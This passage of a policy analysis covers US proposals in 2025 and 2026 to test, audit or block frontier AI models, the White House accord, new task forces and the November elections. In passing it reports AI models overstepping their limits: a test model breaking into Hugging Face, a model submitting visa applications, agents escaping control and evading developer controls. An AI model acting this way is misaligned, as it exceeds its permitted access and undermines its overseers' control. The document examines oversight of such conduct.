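The oldest pending proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, predates the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model outside a federal testing program. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The tests, some of them classified, would look for dangers such as loss of control and adversaries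 using a model as a weapon.

ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that the bill forbids deployment unless the developer complies with the program. A developer could apparently comply by submitting its model and cooperating, so a bad result would not by itself keep the model off the market. The senators wanted to gather evidence before setting permanent rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a system of oversight, which could include licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the options also include nationalization, as a way to prevent or manage AI far more capable than people. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since 29 September 2025.

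In Senate negotiations, Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

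Under the Senate plan, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test its products, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. SB 1047 had also demanded reasonable care, but the state would have had to take a developer to court to enforce this.

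*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. The senators left for the election recess without advancing it.

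On 29 September Cruz blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board. The bill provided for access to models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Trump's voluntary June order and the 90 days the White House had considered in May. Cruz was negotiating his own bill, so his objection does not show that he opposed every kind of federal review.

On 7 October Cantwell published a plan under which NIST would write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously, and auditors would verify before release that developers had met federal safeguards. Developers would also have to report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The duty to report a loss of control would cover the summer's incidents better than SB 53 does.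 But Cantwell did not name an official who could block a model that failed its audit, and without one a failed audit might lead only to a fine or bad publicity.

**Anthropic's draft.** On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess each developer and its frontier models.
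2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill must tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
3. The department may ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge may do so only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

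The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The two numbers match those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not require the danger to be imminent.

In 2024 Anthropic had objected to letting courts issue orders against developers before any harm had occurred. Its own draft now relied on such orders, though only for imminent disasters, and would forbid every federal agency except Commerce to suspend a model. That ban would not have helped Anthropic in June, when Commerce forced two of its models offline. The requirement to persuade a judge would have protected the company much better.

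Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, such as California's. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if the bill would be strong enough.

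Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November. The bill would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review covered models before their release and again after substantial modifications. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

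Nine days later Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections. Maloy said the bill left room for Utah, whose AI bill the White House had opposed in February, to set its own safeguards.

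The table compares the main proposals. A dash means that official summaries and news reports mention no rule.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Deadline | Appeal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Deployment outside the testing program | Energy Department runs the tests | Whether the developer complied | Program starts within 90 days of enactment | — | — |
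| Senate negotiations | Model judged unsafe | Federal government, details unsettled | Reasonable precautions, not yet defined | — | Federal court | Blocks state laws on certain risks |
| Cantwell's framework | Planned release of a covered model | NIST sets standards, auditors check them | Compliance with federal safeguards | Audit before release | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Over $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Evaluator reports within 72 hours | A judge must approve first | Overrides certain state laws |
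| American AI Security Act | Release or substantial modification | NSA | Whether the developer carried out NSA recommendations | 30 days, plus up to 30 | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | — | — | — | "Due process", no details | Federal floor |

### A finding one week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday 14 June 2027. At noon on Monday 7 June, an outside evaluator finishes its assessment and concludes that the model could help an unskilled attacker disable a city's water supply. It estimates the damage from one attack at $300 million. The developer believes its safeguards will stop most such requests and wants to launch on time.

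Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator may not have to report this, because $300 million is well below the threshold. Four similar attacks would cause $1.2 billion in damage, but the bill would have to specify whether separate attacks count together. If they do, the evaluator has until noon on Thursday to tell Commerce. The department then has a day and a half of working time before the weekend to prepare a case and ask a judge for a temporary order. Judges can issue such orders that quickly, but if none comes by Monday, the developer can launch.

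Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would already be reviewing the model. If its 30-day review were due to end on 14 June, the agency could extend it to 14 July and recommend stricter safeguards, which the developer would generally have to adopt before launching. But if the agency let the deadline pass, the developer could release the model despite the evaluator's warning. Congress could close this gap by letting an unresolved finding of serious danger pause the deadline for a short, fixed time.

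The Senate's duty of care would put pressure on the developer even before anyone blocked the model, because a company that ignored a warning like this would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable precautions. If the government did block the release and the order stayed in force during the lawsuit, the developer could win after six months and find that competitors had overtaken its model. If the order were suspended during the case, customers could use the dangerous model for those six months.

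The SAFE AI Act's wording would let the developer argue that a model the public cannot yet use poses no immediate danger. That argument would be convincing if the developer agreed to postpone the launch, but not if it insisted on launching on 14 June. Under Cantwell's framework, the auditor could find that the model did not meet federal safeguards, but it is unclear who would then stop the release. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer that had complied with the testing program could probably launch.

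The best outcome may be a launch on 14 June with the dangerous requests blocked, followed by another test before the developer lifts the block. If a bill let officials only approve or ban a release, they would have to either accept the risk or withhold the model from millions of harmless users.

### Models still inside the company

None of this would help if the danger came from a developer's own use of an unreleased model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 30 November, addressed that problem with five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government would be able to block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined administrative process.

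Amodei also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. This would give people time to study a model before its mistakes could affect the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. The longer wait would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, not during research on a new model.

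Some members of Congress wanted much stricter limits. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. The House bill would also pause work on models trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold. The pause would also forbid companies to modify covered systems, which could prevent them from retraining a model to fix a newly discovered weakness.

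Representative Pramila Jayapal's October framework would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, much like the licensing proposals of 2023. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would also need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The government would decide whether a company may operate at all, so a dispute about one model could put the whole business at risk.

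### Delay and the race with China

Critics of stop powers warn that delays would help China. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A full 60-day NSA review could use up a sixth to a third of that lead. The loss would be smaller if the review ran alongside the developer's own tests. A deadline that favours the developer also limits how long officials can hold up a harmless model.

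Frequent releases would make it harder for the NSA to finish reviews on time. Freedom Bunker counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If each had needed a 30-day review, the NSA would have been examining several Google models at once, along with those of other companies. If the agency missed a deadline, Gottheimer's bill would allow the model to go on sale without a completed review.

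An emergency power avoids most of this harm, because it affects only the models that worry officials. Blocking a leading model for months would still set its developer back, so Thune was too optimistic when he said Congress could address the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race at all. A block would be easier to justify if no comparable model were already available, from China or anywhere else, because attackers could otherwise switch to it. Officials should have to check that before they act.

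### Who would control the officials

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The June order against Anthropic shows the concern is serious. But Amodei had called for a defined process, and his company's draft would require a judge's approval. A judge could demand evidence and could spot whether the government was treating one company differently from its competitors, though classified evidence would make that harder.

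Officials might also fail to use the power when they should. Under Anthropic's draft, only Commerce could take a case to the judge. If the president considered the danger a hoax, or wanted to protect a friendly company, Commerce might not act on an evaluator's warning. Letting a second body, such as an independent board, bring cases would reduce that risk. It would also create another opportunity for misuse, so the judge's standard of proof would have to be clear.

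The triggers in the current proposals are weak because they depend on judgement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that "serious and immediate danger" is a standard of judgement, not a measurement. California's November recommendations, which include a power to order immediate shutdowns, have the same weakness. Anthropic's threshold sounds more precise, but someone still has to estimate the damage from an attack that has never happened, and one careful expert could estimate $300 million while another estimates $3 billion.

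### Who could run the tests

Government testers may lack the methods to make these decisions well. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argued for licensing private evaluators. It said that nobody can yet tell when testers have done enough to call a model safe, and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to find out.

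Gottheimer doubts that private testers could replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Both sides are partly right, and they can divide the work. Private testers could look for weaknesses in ordinary software, and cleared officials at the NSA or the national laboratories could test whether a model helps with classified weapons work.

The lack of a complete safety test is also a bigger problem for routine approval than for emergencies, because an agency has to conclude that it has missed nothing important before approving a model but needs to show only one serious danger to suspend it. Other experts can try to reproduce that finding. In the water supply example, a second team could repeat the evaluator's test within the week. This is a reason to start with a suspension power while researchers develop better tests, though the public would remain exposed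 to dangers nobody had looked for.

### An advantage for the largest developers

Le Pogam also argued that rules written around the leading laboratories would let those laboratories shape the rules and keep newcomers out. Hot Air, a conservative site, alleged that Anthropic's plan would rely on evaluators with financial and personal ties to the company. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would need testers and lawyers before it had much revenue, as it would under a licensing system. Federal testing at public expense would help newcomers more than requiring them to hire private evaluators.

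The conflict of interest is easier to fix, for instance through government or pooled funding, which Anthropic had proposed in June. But the company's October draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that sent Commerce a 72-hour warning might therefore put its largest client's launch at risk.

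## The White House accord and the November elections, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, while senators were still negotiating over a power to block unsafe models, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their own models, hire outside auditors and report the results to their own boards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

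The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its title from Trump's preferred name for AI. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use that name where the law allows. Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

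### What the companies promised

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
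2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking responds to the summer's breaches. Because monitoring starts during training, the promise would also cover unreleased models like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

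The accord's audit is much weaker. Like the audits in Illinois, it need not assess whether a company's rules are strict enough. Illinois will at least require companies to publish redacted audit reports, while under the accord the findings go to the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, although they will meet regularly to develop standards.

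A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. The FTC's ban on deception might apply to a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026), and Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

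The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. This is evidence that a company can restrain itself without a law. But OpenAI made that decision alone, and the accord would not have given anyone outside the company the power to make it.

### Compared with the promises of 2023

Five of the six companies had already made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and xAI was the exception.

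| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, in two rounds | Six |
| Testing | People inside and outside the company test new models before release | Companies monitor models during training and deployment, with no specific promise of a test before release |
| Role of outsiders | Test the model | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Publication | Reports on models' capabilities and limitations | No promise to publish |
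| Cooperation | Share information about risks | Meet regularly to develop standards |
| Theft of model parameters | Protect unreleased parameters | No specific promise |
| Models that break into systems | No separate promise | Ensure that models do not do this |
| Oversight within the company | No board committee | Internal team and independent board committee |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord is better at making someone inside the company responsible for acting on a warning, but worse at informing the public. That weakness matters less than it would have in 2023, because California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model.

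The two presidents also expected different things to follow. When Biden's officials announced the second round of commitments, they said the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action", according to the White House text on Longterm Wiki. Seven weeks later, Biden ordered the largest developers to report their training runs and test results. On the day of the 2026 signing, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI's growth.

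He had been more willing to involve the government in June, when his early-access order invited companies to give federal testers their models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House had since gone "in the other direction". The accord left the June process in place but gave officials no access to models and no part in choosing auditors.

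### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC;
- Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering;
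- Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office.

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

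The Force has 120 days to write a report for Trump. The period began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, not at the announcement, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027.

The report will cover AI's risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. At its first meeting the Force also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

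Published accounts of the charter describe a body that coordinates and advises but cannot itself fine a company or block a model. Its leaders have still tried to pressure developers. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week they warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter reportedly asks the Force to consider whether such warnings should be a legal duty. Unless they become one, a developer that waits a month to report a harmless escape from a test may anger the officials but faces no federal fine. From 1 January 2027, New York could fine the same developer if the escape counted as a critical safety incident under the RAISE Act. Congress would normally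 have to pass a law to create a federal duty, though Trump could try to impose one under the Defense Production Act, as Biden did.

Two House Democrats with their own AI bills criticized the Force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The history of the AI Safety Institute supports Trahan's point, since a new president changed its name and purpose within months of taking office. But a task force can work faster than Congress, and if the Force issued a report recommending mandatory incident reporting, Republicans would find the idea harder to dismiss.

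### The Justice Department and the FTC

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its leaders are Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The memorandum behind it is dated 13 October. According to the National Law Review, the task force will coordinate the department's civil and criminal cases on AI, recommend priorities and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

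The department's stated targets are foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other illegal purposes. But the new body also takes over the work of the AI Litigation Task Force, which the department had created in January to sue states over their AI laws. The same officials will therefore coordinate both kinds of case, and will also advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation".

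This reorganization did not end the legal threat to the states, although the department had not yet challenged a frontier safety law in court.

Prosecutors are supposed to notify the task force, at its request, when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval. The National Law Review expects the notices to slow investigations and to give companies' lawyers another office to lobby. But central coordination could also stop two offices from making conflicting demands of the same laboratory.

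The FTC was meanwhile investigating the laboratories. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The commission had announced no finding against any of the companies. Ferguson's position is awkward because he leads the agency investigating these companies and also helps run a group that relies on their voluntary cooperation.

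### Deadlines for the accord

Members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement on what the participants agreed.

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
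- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The second deadline falls about twelve days before the Force's report is due, so Clayton's group could tell Trump which companies had complied. However, the companies did not agree to publish the auditors' names or findings, and a company that only aims to hold a meeting can postpone it without violating the accord.

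The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies will hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. They have four weeks to find auditors, while Illinois gave developers almost 18 months before its audit requirement begins. A company that already works with an evaluator could easily meet the deadline, but others might hire whoever is available.

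The last layer depends on directors who can resist pressure, and an episode at Nvidia in November gives reason to doubt that they can. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Five days later, according to Lau and colleagues, the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors. The dispute did not concern model safety, but it shows that a signatory's board reversed a major decision when the White House intervened. A safety committee might face similar pressure over a model the president wanted released.

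### The elections of 3 November

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and they will hold the Senate by 56 to 44. They also took six governorships from Republicans, which gives them 30, their first majority since 2011.

More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues read the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. The poll is weaker evidence of support for frontier safety laws because it combined AI with data centres, which many communities oppose for reasons such as electricity costs. Trump had acknowledged this opposition at the September signing, where he said the companies would give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

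AI companies and their investors had funded both sides of the campaign. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. These figures are early commitments, not totals spent by election day. The Democrats' victory does not show which group's spending was more effective, because both groups planned to support candidates from both parties.

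The state results may have quicker effects. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Every state that had enacted a frontier safety law by then had a Democratic governor, so there are now more states where such a law could pass. But many of the winning candidates had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, and may start with those issues.

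### What Congress can do in January

Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a committee to protect their authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has not said whether he supports a new committee.

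Schumer promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration's part in the affair, but Lau and colleagues record no commitment from him or Jeffries to hold a vote on a particular frontier safety bill. Their existing options include Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor, and proposals for a power to stop dangerous models.

Whatever Democrats choose will normally need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoes it, an override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. They could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as next year's defence bill, but he could still refuse to sign it.

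Congress can investigate without the president's approval. Democrats and outside groups have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Committees could subpoena the companies' internal records of the summer's breaches and ask the Commerce Department for the evidence behind its June order against Anthropic.
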